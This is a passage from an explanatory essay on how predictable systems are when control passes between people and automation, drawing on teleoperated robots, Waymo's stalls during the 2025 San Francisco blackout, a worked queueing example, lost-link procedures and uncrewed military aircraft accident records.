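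The basic version compared the robot's movement with what an automatic planner would have chosen, and switched control between the operator and the robot when the difference became large. An operator who slowed down to look at something could therefore trigger a takeover. The improved version also used a webcam to estimate whether the operator was looking at the screen, and used the robot's path to infer whether the operator was exploring. It left control with an operator who was attentively exploring, and could take over from one who was looking away while the robot moved.

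| Average per trial | Basic version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| All changes of control | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Changes made by the software | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| Struggles for control, as counted by the experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Time to finish | 283 s | 272 s |

Control changed hands about every 10 seconds under the basic version and every 17 seconds under the improved one. Operators also made fewer changes themselves, about 11 instead of 17, presumably because they had less control to take back. All the differences except the one in finishing time were statistically significant.

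The improved version also made collisions more predictable. Ten of the thirteen participants had none, compared with five under the basic version, and the standard deviation in collisions fell from 1.24 to 0.44. Most participants who had collisions under the basic version blamed them on the struggles for control. Reported workload did not differ significantly between the two versions.

This is some of the best evidence that poorly chosen handoffs do harm, because the same people did the same task with both versions. But the improved version changed both the reasons for switching and the number of switches. It may have prevented collisions by leaving attentive operators in control, by taking over from inattentive ones, or both. The participants were also mostly young men from a university rather than professional operators.

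Panagopoulos and colleagues describe two other approaches from earlier work. In one, one side proposes a change of control, and it happens only if the other agrees. In the other, the operator and the software negotiate, with each conceding over time. Requiring agreement should prevent a struggle over control, but it adds a delay and fails if the person who must agree has stopped paying attention.

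The person and the machine can also share control, which avoids discrete handoffs. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, studied a robot arm that helps a user pick up a piece of food. An existing method waited until it was confident which piece the user wanted, which took 29.4 seconds on average, and it gave help only 31% of the time. Their method moved the fork toward all the likely pieces from the start and narrowed its aim as the user steered. With it, users reached their goals faster and moved the joystick less.

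Sharing control has its own risks, so fewer handoffs don't guarantee predictable behavior. Javdani and colleagues warn that combining two sound decisions can cause a catastrophic failure if nobody checks the result. For example, if a user steers left around a post and the software steers right, averaging their commands sends the robot straight into it. The researchers' method avoids this by taking the user's actions into account when choosing the robot's.

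### Timing, notice and initiative

Scallen and colleagues' remedy for oscillation is a dwell time for people and machines, a minimum period during which a task may not change hands. This rule would have limited how often the basic version of the robot could take control back from its operator. A coding agent could follow a similar rule by saving its questions for the end of each stage.

A minimum time between changes can also do harm by keeping the wrong party in charge. Hespanha and Morse note that with nonlinear systems, a forced wait can let the deviation grow without limit before the supervisor may switch again. With a 15-second minimum, an operator who has just returned control to a robot could not immediately stop it from driving into a wall. A safer rule would restrict only routine changes and always allow an emergency stop.

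Hespanha and Morse analyzed an alternative called hysteresis, in which the supervisor switches only if another controller looks better by a clear margin. With a margin of 20%, for example, the supervisor would ignore a small fluctuation in the scores but switch immediately after a serious failure. They proved that for a class of linear systems, a suitable margin keeps switching slow enough on average. An AI agent following this rule would ask only when its doubt is well above the usual level, instead of whenever it slightly exceeds a threshold. This would require the agent to estimate its own doubt accurately, which agents often fail to do on open-ended tasks.

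People seem to handle changes of control better when the changes are regular or announced, though the evidence is thin. In the driving studies, people did better when returns of control were regular or expected. The pilots who coped with 15-second turns had a fixed cycle, apart from occasional automation failures, and a display that showed each change. The robot operators who struggled for control faced takeovers that depended on the software's assessments. These studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

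A schedule also helps people who aren't involved in the task. If an agent asks for decisions at ten and at three, a colleague can predict when it will need someone, and the user can arrange to be there. If it asks whenever it is uncertain, it may ask less often, but nobody can plan for the requests. Parasuraman and colleagues' 1996 experiment tested a compromise in which one group returned to manual control at a set time, but only if they needed it.

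It matters who initiates a handoff, partly because users who interrupt an agent have chosen the moment and know why they are stepping in. When the agent interrupts, the user has to stop other work and figure out what is happening. But people can initiate a handoff only if they notice that one is needed, and the Tempe operator noticed too late. Letting only users initiate handoffs would prevent unwelcome interruptions but also some necessary ones.

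## When the machine must wait for a person

When a machine must wait for a person's answer before continuing, what it does next depends on whether someone is free at that moment, which most observers cannot know. In the invented approval-gate example, one absent approver made a task's duration much harder to predict. In San Francisco on December 20, 2025, hundreds of driverless taxis depended on the same remote staff, who could not keep up.

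### The San Francisco blackout

That day, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and takes turns. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the taxis, designs its cars to do the same. But a car sometimes asks a remote employee, who can advise it but does not steer it, to confirm that it can safely proceed. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these employees are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

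Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to the state commission that regulates taxi services. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, and for about five hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. Around 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume and the answers slowed. The cars wait until someone answers, so some stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m., began parking the cars or sending them back to depots, and resumed most of the service the next day.

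Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In their accounts of a March 2026 city hearing, KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported the number of stops as the number of cars. Both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice as many as were in the area.

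Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Dividing the number of long stops by the number of crossings would not give a failure rate, because some of the long stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

City officials said at the hearing that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and first responders had to move two others. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company get its cars off the streets.

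Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation step "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new, and that the step had worked in smaller outages. The main change to the cars since then has given them more autonomy. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. An internal alert also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo told the supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added.

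### How a small queue becomes a long one

Outsiders could not have calculated when the remote staff would run out of capacity. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their self-driving vehicles needed remote help, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's March 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The numbers in the following example are therefore invented.

Suppose that 800 cars share ten remote staff and that each request takes one minute to answer. The staff can then answer ten requests a minute. If each car asks once every four hours, they receive:

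800 cars / 240 minutes ≈ 3.3 requests per minute

This keeps about three of the ten people busy. If requests come at random times, only about one in 400 has to wait for someone to be free.

Now a blackout makes each car ask once every ten minutes:

800 cars / 10 minutes = 80 requests per minute

The staff can still answer only ten requests a minute, so about 70 are left over after the first minute. Within ten minutes, around 440 cars have stopped. Because a stopped car makes no new requests, the queue levels off when only 100 cars are still driving. Each of them makes a request every ten minutes, which adds up to the ten requests a minute that the staff can handle. The other 700 cars are standing still, and each stop lasts about 70 minutes.

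The table shows where the queue settles for different rates of asking.

| Driving time between a car's requests | Requests per minute with all cars driving | Length of each stop | Cars stopped at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3.3 | About 1 minute | About 3 |
| 2 hours | 6.7 | About 1 minute | About 7 |
| 1 hour | 13.3 | 20 minutes | 200 |
| 30 minutes | 26.7 | 50 minutes | 500 |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 70 minutes | 700 |

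The stops hardly get longer when each car goes from sending a request every four hours to every two. They become about twenty times as long when the rate doubles again to once an hour, because the staff can handle only about one request per car every 80 minutes. A manager who checked response times during a few small outages would see almost no sign of trouble, which may be why Waymo's experience with smaller outages did not prepare it for this one.

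Surfing Complexity's *Saturation* (2025), a blog post about the blackout, points out that a company can rent more computers at short notice but cannot bring in more trained people that quickly. In its example, answering every request promptly during the blackout would take more than 70 staff, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

The order in which staff answer requests also affects how long cars wait. The legal scholar Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. If staff answer the oldest request first, they may clear a car that cannot move because the car in front is still waiting for its own answer. Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow far longer than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo has not published enough about its queue to test this.

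### Why separate cars stop together

Each Waymo drives itself, and on a normal day one car's problems are mostly unrelated to another's. The blackout made many cars uncertain at once, and they all sent requests for help to the same people. Emergency hotline staff also fell behind, which Waymo attributed to the same surge in requests.

A comparison of two invented fleets, each with 800 cars, shows what this does to predictability. In the first fleet, each car is stuck 1% of the time, independently of the others. In the second, all the cars are stuck together 1% of the time. Both fleets average eight stuck cars, and a passenger who orders a ride has the same 1% chance of getting a stuck car from either. But the standard deviations are very different:

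independent cars: √(800 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 2.8 cars

cars that stop together: 800 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 80 cars

A city with the first fleet can plan for a handful of stuck cars at any time and will rarely have more than 16, while a city with the second usually has none and occasionally has 800. The auditor in the approval-gate example could forecast accurately only because the approver's absences were independent. If one person approves every task, a single sick day can delay all the tasks due that day.

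If fifty coding agents send their approval requests to one engineer, they all stop when the engineer is on a plane and can't answer. They may also stop while the engineer is at the desk, if a server fails and all fifty ask what to do in the same minute.

Removing the shared check would not make the cars fully independent, because they also share software and can make the same mistake. In May 2026, seven Waymos drove between traffic cones into active construction lanes on Bay Area freeways, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026). Waymo temporarily restricted its freeway driving. After further incidents in construction zones, the state ordered it off California's freeways in November, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). A car that had stopped at the cones and waited for advice would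 probably have annoyed the drivers behind it but would not have entered the work zone.

### Was the human check to blame?

Defenders of the confirmation step can argue that it may have prevented collisions in some of the 7,000 crossings because a person looked first. Until about 5 p.m., staff were apparently answering quickly enough, and the cars got through the dark intersections without notable trouble, as intended. A car that stands still for ten minutes usually does less harm than one that drives into cross traffic, unless it is blocking an ambulance.

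Nobody outside Waymo can say how many collisions the step prevented, if any. The company has not published how many of the crossings involved a request, or how often the staff told a car to wait. It says its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. That figure covers the cars and their remote staff together, so it does not show how much the staff contribute.

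The staff can also be wrong. Markey's report cites a federal investigation, which found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo had told the senator that its cars can reject an assistant's suggestion.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo's problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, because the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having problems. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations and for backup staff in case of a catastrophic failure. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts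 Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that both also want extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size. Koopman worries most about an earthquake, when blocked roads would do far more damage.

These criticisms are a good reason not to conclude from the blackout that robotaxis should never ask for help. But staffing levels and what a car does while it waits are part of the system, so blaming them does not show that the human check made the system more predictable. The check probably made it more predictable on ordinary days, but made it less predictable on the evening of the blackout, when the city most needed to know where the cars would be.

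California's new rules deal mainly with emergency services. Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, using staff who know the vehicle's situation, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency officials can also order a company to keep its cars out of an area. A federal bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would require similar hotlines nationwide and give companies two minutes to comply with such an order.

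The Assembly's overview mentions no limit on how long a car may wait for its own remote staff. Companies must now report when a car becomes immobilized in a traffic lane, and whether several cars were immobilized at once. A car counts as immobilized only if someone had to retrieve it or drive it away. Over 96% of the long stops in the blackout ended with the car driving on, so a company would not have to report them. The state's utilities commission has its own measure, which includes them because it counts stops of two minutes or more.

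Waymo's later record is mixed. After the fireworks on July 4, 2026, driverless cars got stuck in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses, according to a letter from the mayor that KQED quotes. On November 18, Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm and paused the service around 11 a.m., which is close to what Koopman had recommended. Even so, one car blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Suspending service early limits how many cars can get stuck, and it does not require anyone to answer hundreds of separate requests.

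### What to do when nobody answers

Designers have to decide in advance what a machine will do if the person doesn't answer. It can stop where it is, continue with its best guess, or move to a state where waiting is safer.

| If nobody answers | Car at a dark signal | Agent that wants to pay for a flight | Drone that has lost its radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stays in the lane | Leaves the booking unfinished | Hovers |
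| Continue | Crosses as at a four-way stop | Pays | Carries on with its task |
| Retreat | Pulls over out of traffic | Places a free hold on the seat and notifies the traveler | Flies back to a chosen landing spot |

It is easy to predict that a single machine will stop, but whether stopping is safe depends on where the machine is. The stop must also be controlled. In October 2021, a rounding error switched off the driving software of a Pony.ai test car, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

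Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stopped state that keeps the risk of a crash low. Smith writes that a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not has arguably failed to reach this condition. On the industry's scale of driving automation, he would class such a car at level 3, where a person must be available to take over, rather than level 4, where the car can handle the situation alone.

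Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often enter a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road, if they cannot communicate with remote staff in time. A rule like this may cover a broken connection but not a long queue, because a car that checks only the connection will keep waiting when the connection works but nobody is free. A limit on how long the car waits would cover both cases.

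Pulling over can also do harm. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise later recalled the software because it could make a car pull over after some collisions when the car should have stayed where it was. California regulators took away the company's permit to run driverless cars after claims that it had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging.

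The Cruise accident is a strong counterexample to the idea that a machine should always resolve its own uncertainty. If the car had needed a person's permission to move after a collision, it would not have dragged the pedestrian. Waiting would have been right in that case because a car with an injured person under it can do terrible harm by moving. In the blackout, waiting caused the problem, since a car blocking a working intersection does more harm the longer it stands there, so a single default would get one of these cases wrong.

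Software agents have the same three options, usually with less at stake in the first few minutes. Suppose the traveler's agent asks for permission to pay and sets a time-out of 30 minutes. Whether the agent treats silence as refusal or consent, the timing is more predictable than with an open-ended wait, because everyone knows the wait will end within half an hour.

The better default when no one has replied depends on the action. The agent can safely keep searching for flights while it waits, because searching changes nothing. Silence should usually count as a refusal for a payment, and always for deleting a database. An approval can also arrive after the facts have changed. If the traveler says yes after fifty minutes, the agent should check that the seat and price haven't changed before it pays, and ask again if they have.

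Operators of uncrewed aircraft have long had to plan for losing the radio link, because an aircraft cannot stop in midair until someone repairs the link. A small drone can hover, but only until its battery runs down. Before takeoff, the crew programs a lost-link procedure. In a typical version, the aircraft waits a set number of seconds in case the link returns, then climbs to improve its chances of picking up the signal. If that fails, it follows a preset route to a holding point and circles there. If the link is still down after a set time, it flies home and lands, or ends the flight at a place the crew chose because people are unlikely to be there.

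Air traffic controllers who have the lost-link plan can predict where the aircraft will go when nobody is controlling it. In this respect a lost-link procedure works like a fixed limit. But the plan can become outdated during the flight. A return route at 100 meters is safe over flat ground, but not if a 150-meter hill now stands between the aircraft and its return point. The crew has to update the route as the aircraft moves, and if they forget, the aircraft may follow the old route into the hill.

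## Accident records of uncrewed aircraft

Lost-link procedures cover the rare flight on which nobody is in control. Otherwise, people and automation share the work of flying an uncrewed aircraft. The US military has tried several ways of dividing that work, so its accident records allow comparisons between designs, which a single crash like the one in Tempe does not.

The best-known comparison is *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a report for the Federal Aviation Administration that sorts the accidents of five types of aircraft by cause. The armed services call accidents mishaps and grade them by cost and injury. At the time, Class A, the most serious grade, covered mishaps that killed or permanently disabled someone, destroyed an aircraft or did at least $1 million in damage.

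### Five ways to divide control

The Army's Hunter needed two pilots. An external pilot stood beside the runway and flew the takeoff by eye, using a controller much like those for model planes. After the climb, this pilot passed control to an internal pilot in a ground control station, who set the altitude, heading and speed with knobs while the autopilot flew the aircraft. The external pilot took control back for the landing.

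The Navy's Pioneer worked similarly, though its internal pilot could also fly with a joystick or let the aircraft follow a programmed route. The Army's smaller Shadow took off from a launcher and usually landed itself. During the flight, its pilot chose altitudes and headings from computer menus. The pilot of an Air Force Predator flew it from the ground with a joystick and pedals, viewing the scene through a camera with a 30-degree field of view. The Air Force's Global Hawk followed a plan from takeoff to landing, and its crew mainly monitored it.

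| Aircraft | Takeoff and landing | Accidents | Accidents involving human factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | External pilot beside the runway | 32 | 15 (47%) |
| Pioneer | External pilot, often with a launcher for takeoff | 239 | 68 (28%) |
| Shadow | Launcher and automatic landing system | 24 | 5 (21%) |
| Predator | Pilot watching a camera image | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Global Hawk | Programmed in advance | 3 | 1 |

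Williams counted poor displays and alarms as human factors, along with crew errors, but put maintenance errors in a separate category. An accident could have several causes.

The Hunter and the Shadow seem the most natural pair to compare, because the Army flew both for surveillance. Human factors contributed to 47% of accidents with the Hunter, which was handed from one pilot to another twice per flight, and 21% with the Shadow, which landed itself. If the true shares were equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

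But the Shadow's figure leaves out six accidents in which the automatic landing system failed. If none of these overlap with the five that involved human factors, together they account for 11 of 24 accidents, or 46%, almost the same as the Hunter's share. To someone near the runway who wants to know whether the aircraft will land safely, a failed landing system is as bad as a pilot's mistake.

Supporters of automation reasonably reply that engineers can repair a faulty landing system once for the whole fleet, but every new external pilot has to learn the awkward skill of steering with left and right reversed when the aircraft flies toward them.

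The difficulty of external piloting, rather than the transfer of control, explains most of the Hunter's human-factors accidents. Seven of the 15 were landing errors by the external pilot and three were takeoff errors. The Pioneer's record is similar, with 46 landing errors and seven takeoff errors among 68 accidents. Only one of the Hunter accidents that Williams describes clearly began with a handoff to an external pilot. That pilot took control without finishing the checks on the control box and missed a switch in the wrong position.

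The designers had automated the easy part of the flight and left the hardest part, the landing, to a person, much as Bainbridge described. This required a handoff, but the landings themselves caused far more accidents than the handoffs did.

### Shares and rates

The share of accidents involving pilot error also depends on how often the aircraft itself fails. If an aircraft has unreliable engines, engine failures cause many of its accidents, so pilot errors make up a small share even if they are frequent per flight hour. Uncrewed aircraft of this period often had cheap parts, including wooden propellers and poor water seals. Mechanical or electrical failures contributed to 65% of the Pioneer's accidents.

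Williams gives no flight hours for the Hunter or the Shadow, so the report cannot show which had more human-factors accidents per hour. The last column gives a rough estimate of that rate for three of the aircraft. It multiplies Williams's human-factors shares by mishap rates through 2003, which Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues (2007) quote in *Birds of Prey* from a review by Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable.

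| Aircraft | Mishaps per 100,000 flight hours | Share involving human factors | Human-factors mishaps per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | 334 | 28% | About 95 |
| Hunter | 55 | 47% | About 26 |
| Predator | 32 | 67% | About 21 |

Ranking the aircraft by their rate of human-factors accidents reverses the order. The Predator has the highest share of accidents involving human factors but the lowest rate of them. The rates in the last column are approximate because the two sources cover different sets of mishaps, but that difference doesn't easily explain why the Pioneer's rate is so much higher.

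### Accidents during a handoff

Handoffs caused few of the accidents in these records, but those cases show how transferring control between stations can bring down an aircraft even when the aircraft and both stations are working.

In one accident, a Shadow's landing system failed and the aircraft was damaged. Its crew sent a command to stop the engine, but the damaged antenna could not receive it. The ground station's software kept the command active while waiting for a reply. The same station then took control of a second Shadow as it approached to land. The second aircraft received the old command, its engine stopped and it crashed. The crew had skipped some of the checklist for transferring control, and no display clearly showed that the command was still active.

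During a Predator handoff between two ground stations, a crew followed the checklist in the wrong order and switched off both the engine and the system that keeps the aircraft stable. The Predator immediately dived and crashed. In July 2004, the Coast Guard was testing an Altair, a close relative of the Predator, and transferred control to a station where the fuel switch was in the wrong position. The engine stopped, but the aircraft was high enough for the crew to restart it.

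Less than two years later, the same kind of mismatch made a safe landing impossible for a Predator B, a larger version of the Predator. US Customs and Border Protection was flying it near Nogales, Arizona, on the night of April 25, 2006. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the other.

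Each console had a lever whose function depended on which console was in control. On the flying console, the forward position let fuel reach the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the camera console, the middle position locked the camera's iris, and the lever usually stayed there. The lever therefore had two modes of the kind that can lead to mode confusion.

When the first console froze, the pilot switched control to the second without consulting the checklist, which required matching the levers first. The lever that had been locking the camera's iris then became the fuel control, and its position cut off the engine's fuel.

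The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but could not tell why. The second console did not normally show engine data in its main display, because the camera operator did not need them, and the station used the same warning tone for every fault. Unsure whether this console had also frozen, the pilot started the lost-link procedure. The aircraft began to follow its programmed route, but without engine power it sank until hills or the horizon blocked the radio signal. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring no one. According to the NTSB, the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if the cause had been clear in time.

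The handoff also caused air traffic controllers to lose track of the aircraft. With its engine off, the aircraft ran on its battery and shut down several systems to save power, including the transponder that reports its identity and altitude. It then glided out of the airspace reserved for it.

The handoff was only one of several factors in the crash. The consoles had frozen nine times in three months, twice on the day of the crash, and staff had treated this as routine. Before the flight, they swapped the main circuit boards of the two consoles, which may have moved the fault to the backup. The pilot had 519 hours on the original Predator, whose console has no such lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. The instructor who should have been in the station was in another building.

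In all these cases, the receiving station held a setting or command that did not match what the aircraft was doing. Factories use bumpless transfer to prevent this kind of mismatch. After the Nogales crash, engineers proposed blocking any transfer while the levers are in different positions. This fixed limit on the handoff would not depend on a pilot remembering a checklist in an emergency.

A checklist can also become a distraction. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*, describe the crash of a Reaper, the Air Force's name for the Predator B, in Nevada in June 2016. A launch crew handed the aircraft over at 8,500 feet to a second crew, who did not realize that the autopilot's minimum altitude was set to 9,000 feet. When the second crew activated that setting while working through the handoff checklist, the aircraft began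 to climb.

The pilot thought the climb was a malfunction and used a command that gives immediate manual control but also turns off automatic stall protection. The pilot reduced power, then went back to the checklist without lowering the nose enough, and missed the stall warnings. The aircraft crashed about two minutes after the handoff. The Nevada pilot should have put the checklist down and flown the aircraft, which is the reverse of the Nogales accident, where the pilot acted without first reading the checklist.

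Similar mistakes happen without a handoff. In August 2006, a Predator pilot at a Nevada base tried to raise the landing gear, pressed the wrong switch and shut off the engine, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*. Williams reports that a key sequence for controlling the Predator's lights was almost the same as one for stopping the engine. Another Predator pilot accidentally erased the aircraft's onboard memory in flight. Better safeguards on dangerous commands would have prevented several of these accidents, with or without a handoff.

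### Accidents with more automation

The Global Hawk's crew had much less to do in flight, but its mission plan could contain mistakes that nobody noticed until the aircraft acted on them. Planning a mission began up to 270 days ahead, and writing and validating the final plan took three to five weeks. On one flight, the aircraft had trouble regulating the temperature of its electronics compartment and landed at a preprogrammed alternate airport.

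After an uncrewed aircraft landed, its crew commanded it to taxi. A bug in the planning software had set the taxi speed at that point on the route to 155 knots, or about 178 miles per hour. The aircraft accelerated until it was going too fast to make a turn, then ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed.

The aircraft did exactly what its plan specified, but the crew could not predict the accident because they were not shown the speed before they gave the command. Anyone who had read the relevant line of the plan could have predicted it, and people had weeks on the ground to find the error. A long review before the task therefore doesn't guarantee predictability if the plan is too large to check properly.

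A Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, crashed in November 2000 after ground handling damaged its antennas. It was hovering at 500 feet, but its altimeter showed 2 feet. When the crew commanded it to land, it descended 2 feet, its software registered a landing, and the engine shut down as designed.

Automation can also fail in the situation it was designed to handle. When the Air Force lost control of a Reaper over Afghanistan in September 2009, the aircraft did not enter its fail-safe mode and had to be shot down, according to Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009).

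These accidents weaken any claim that a more autonomous aircraft is necessarily more predictable. In both these and the handoff accidents, a command the crew did not know about determined what the aircraft would do next, whether it came from the old engine command, the camera lever or the taxi speed. Williams likewise found that many mishaps involved poor information about what the crew had commanded the aircraft to do. Handoffs create more opportunities for hidden commands because each station has its own settings, but a long preprogrammed plan also creates many.

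### How the Predator's record changed

Nullmeyer and colleagues studied the Predator's first 30 Class A mishaps, which happened between 1997 and 2006. According to the Air Force Safety Center, operators were responsible for 40% of the first 15 mishaps and 80% of the next 15. The overall mishap rate fell by more than half over that time, which suggests that the rate of operator-caused mishaps did not rise even though their share doubled.

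| | 1997–2003 | 2004–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Class A mishaps | 15 | 15 |
| Mishaps attributed to operators | 6 | 12 |
| Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours | 23 | Just under 11 |
| Of these, attributed to operators | About 9 | About 9 |
| Of these, from other causes | About 14 | About 2 |

By this estimate, operators caused about as many mishaps per flight hour as before. Their share of mishaps doubled because engineers had fixed many of the mechanical problems. A human check on a software agent could likewise look worse over time, as the software improves and the person's errors make up most of those that remain.

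Holding steady may even have been an achievement, because the number of Predator crews more than doubled during the later period and new crew members had less experience. New pilots typically had one tour in other aircraft, where earlier pilots had two or three. At least half of new sensor operators, who work the cameras, came straight from basic training.

Control of the Predator normally passed between crews twice on a mission. One crew near the airfield handled the takeoff, another flew the mission, often from far away, and the first took back control to land. Several of the later mishaps involved uncertainty about whether an instructor or a student was in control, not whether a person or a machine was. All the Class A landing mishaps happened in the later period. Pilots landed with delayed controls and a narrow view, and sometimes continued a poor approach when they should have tried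 again. Automatic landing would remove these errors, but a fair test would also have to count the landing system's own errors, such as the Shadow's six failures.

*Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008) analyzed 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents from 1997 to 2005 for recurring combinations of an immediate error and its underlying causes. Of these, 48 were related to the crew. Two combinations, both consistent with crews misperceiving the situation around the aircraft, accounted for 57% of the crew-related cases. Most of the cases originated in the organization or the technology.

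This fits the research on people who lose track of what a machine is doing, but the pilot's distance from the aircraft is a competing explanation. A pilot on the ground cannot hear the air or feel the vibration that precedes a stall, as a pilot in a cockpit can, and would lack these cues even if the aircraft had no automation.

The Predator and Reaper are different aircraft, but crews fly both from the same type of ground station. *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (Taranto, 2013) compared 88 Predator and Reaper mishaps from 2006 to 2011 that involved human error. It found no significant difference between the aircraft in the types of error, except in one category concerning organizational climate. Taranto concludes that standards for human performance should depend on the station rather than the aircraft. With only 88 cases, the study could have missed real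 differences, but the result supports treating the machine, the people and the controls as one system.

By then the Reaper had a lifetime rate of 4.58 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 7.58 for the Predator. Since human errors were similar for both aircraft, part of the gap may come from the Reaper's better hardware. The Reaper costs more than twice as much and has a turbine engine instead of a piston engine.

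### The Reaper and crewed aircraft

If frequent handoffs were a major source of accidents, we would expect the Reaper to have a higher accident rate than aircraft whose pilots sit in the cockpit for the whole flight. New aircraft of all kinds tend to have more accidents, and the simple comparisons in which uncrewed aircraft do worse usually set a new one against a crewed aircraft that has flown for decades. Jaussi and Hoffmann therefore compared the Reaper with six crewed Air Force aircraft after each had flown the same number of hours. The table gives Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, counted from the start of each aircraft's service.

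| Aircraft | After 100,000 hours | After 225,000 hours | After 506,250 hours | After 1,139,063 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | 11.5 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| F-16 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| F-15 | 10.6 | 8.8 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| A-10 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| U-2 | 13.3 | 7.7 | 6.1 | |
| B-1 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 | |
| F-22 | 6.4 | 5.8 | | |

The Reaper's record is well within the range of the others. Because these rates are cumulative, they understate how much it improved. It had about 11 or 12 mishaps in its first 100,000 hours and about 28 in the next million or so, a rate of 2.7 per 100,000 hours.

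The comparison somewhat favors the Reaper. The F-15, F-16 and A-10 reached a million hours in the mid-1980s, when flying was more dangerous throughout the Air Force. The F-22, which passed 100,000 hours only a year after the Reaper, had a lower accident rate at every point. Fighters also fly more demanding maneuvers than the Reaper, which spends much of its time circling.

Jaussi and Hoffmann found a statistically significant difference only between the Reaper and the F-16. But their tests assume independent observations, and each cumulative rate includes all the earlier accidents. They present the tests as describing the differences between the rates, not as a basis for statistical conclusions.

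Even so, this is good evidence against a strong version of the argument about handoffs, because a system that routinely passes control between crews can have about as few serious accidents as one that does not. This evidence doesn't show that the handoffs are harmless, since the Reaper might have even fewer accidents without them.

### More recent figures

According to the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, mishap rates for its most popular drones, the Shadow and the Gray Eagle, rose in fiscal years 2019 to 2021. Equipment failures still caused most mishaps, but mishaps related to human error increased significantly.

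The Army links its safety problems to rapid growth in demand for these aircraft. The Air Force's use of the Predator also grew quickly, but the Predator's mishap rate fell, so rapid growth does not always raise the rate.

The Air Force had 271 Class A to C drone mishaps between fiscal 2011 and 2017, or about 39 a year, and the count showed no clear trend, according to Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011*. Mishaps per flight hour could still have fallen if drones flew more each year. The Reaper fleet passed 100,000 total flight hours in fiscal 2010 and had almost 1.4 million by the end of fiscal 2017.

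More recent totals are harder to use because they combine crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024) reports that the Air Force had 24 Class A mishaps of all kinds in fiscal 2022 and 29 in fiscal 2023. That year, a Reaper's spinning propeller killed a woman during ground testing. Her death is relevant to the aircraft's safety, but it has little to do with how well a crew can predict what a Reaper will do in the air.

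The definition of a Class A mishap has also changed, with the cost threshold rising from $1 million to $2 million and later to $2.5 million. A Predator that bounced on landing and needed $1.5 million in repairs would have been Class A in 2004 but Class B in 2018.

### From accidents to predictability

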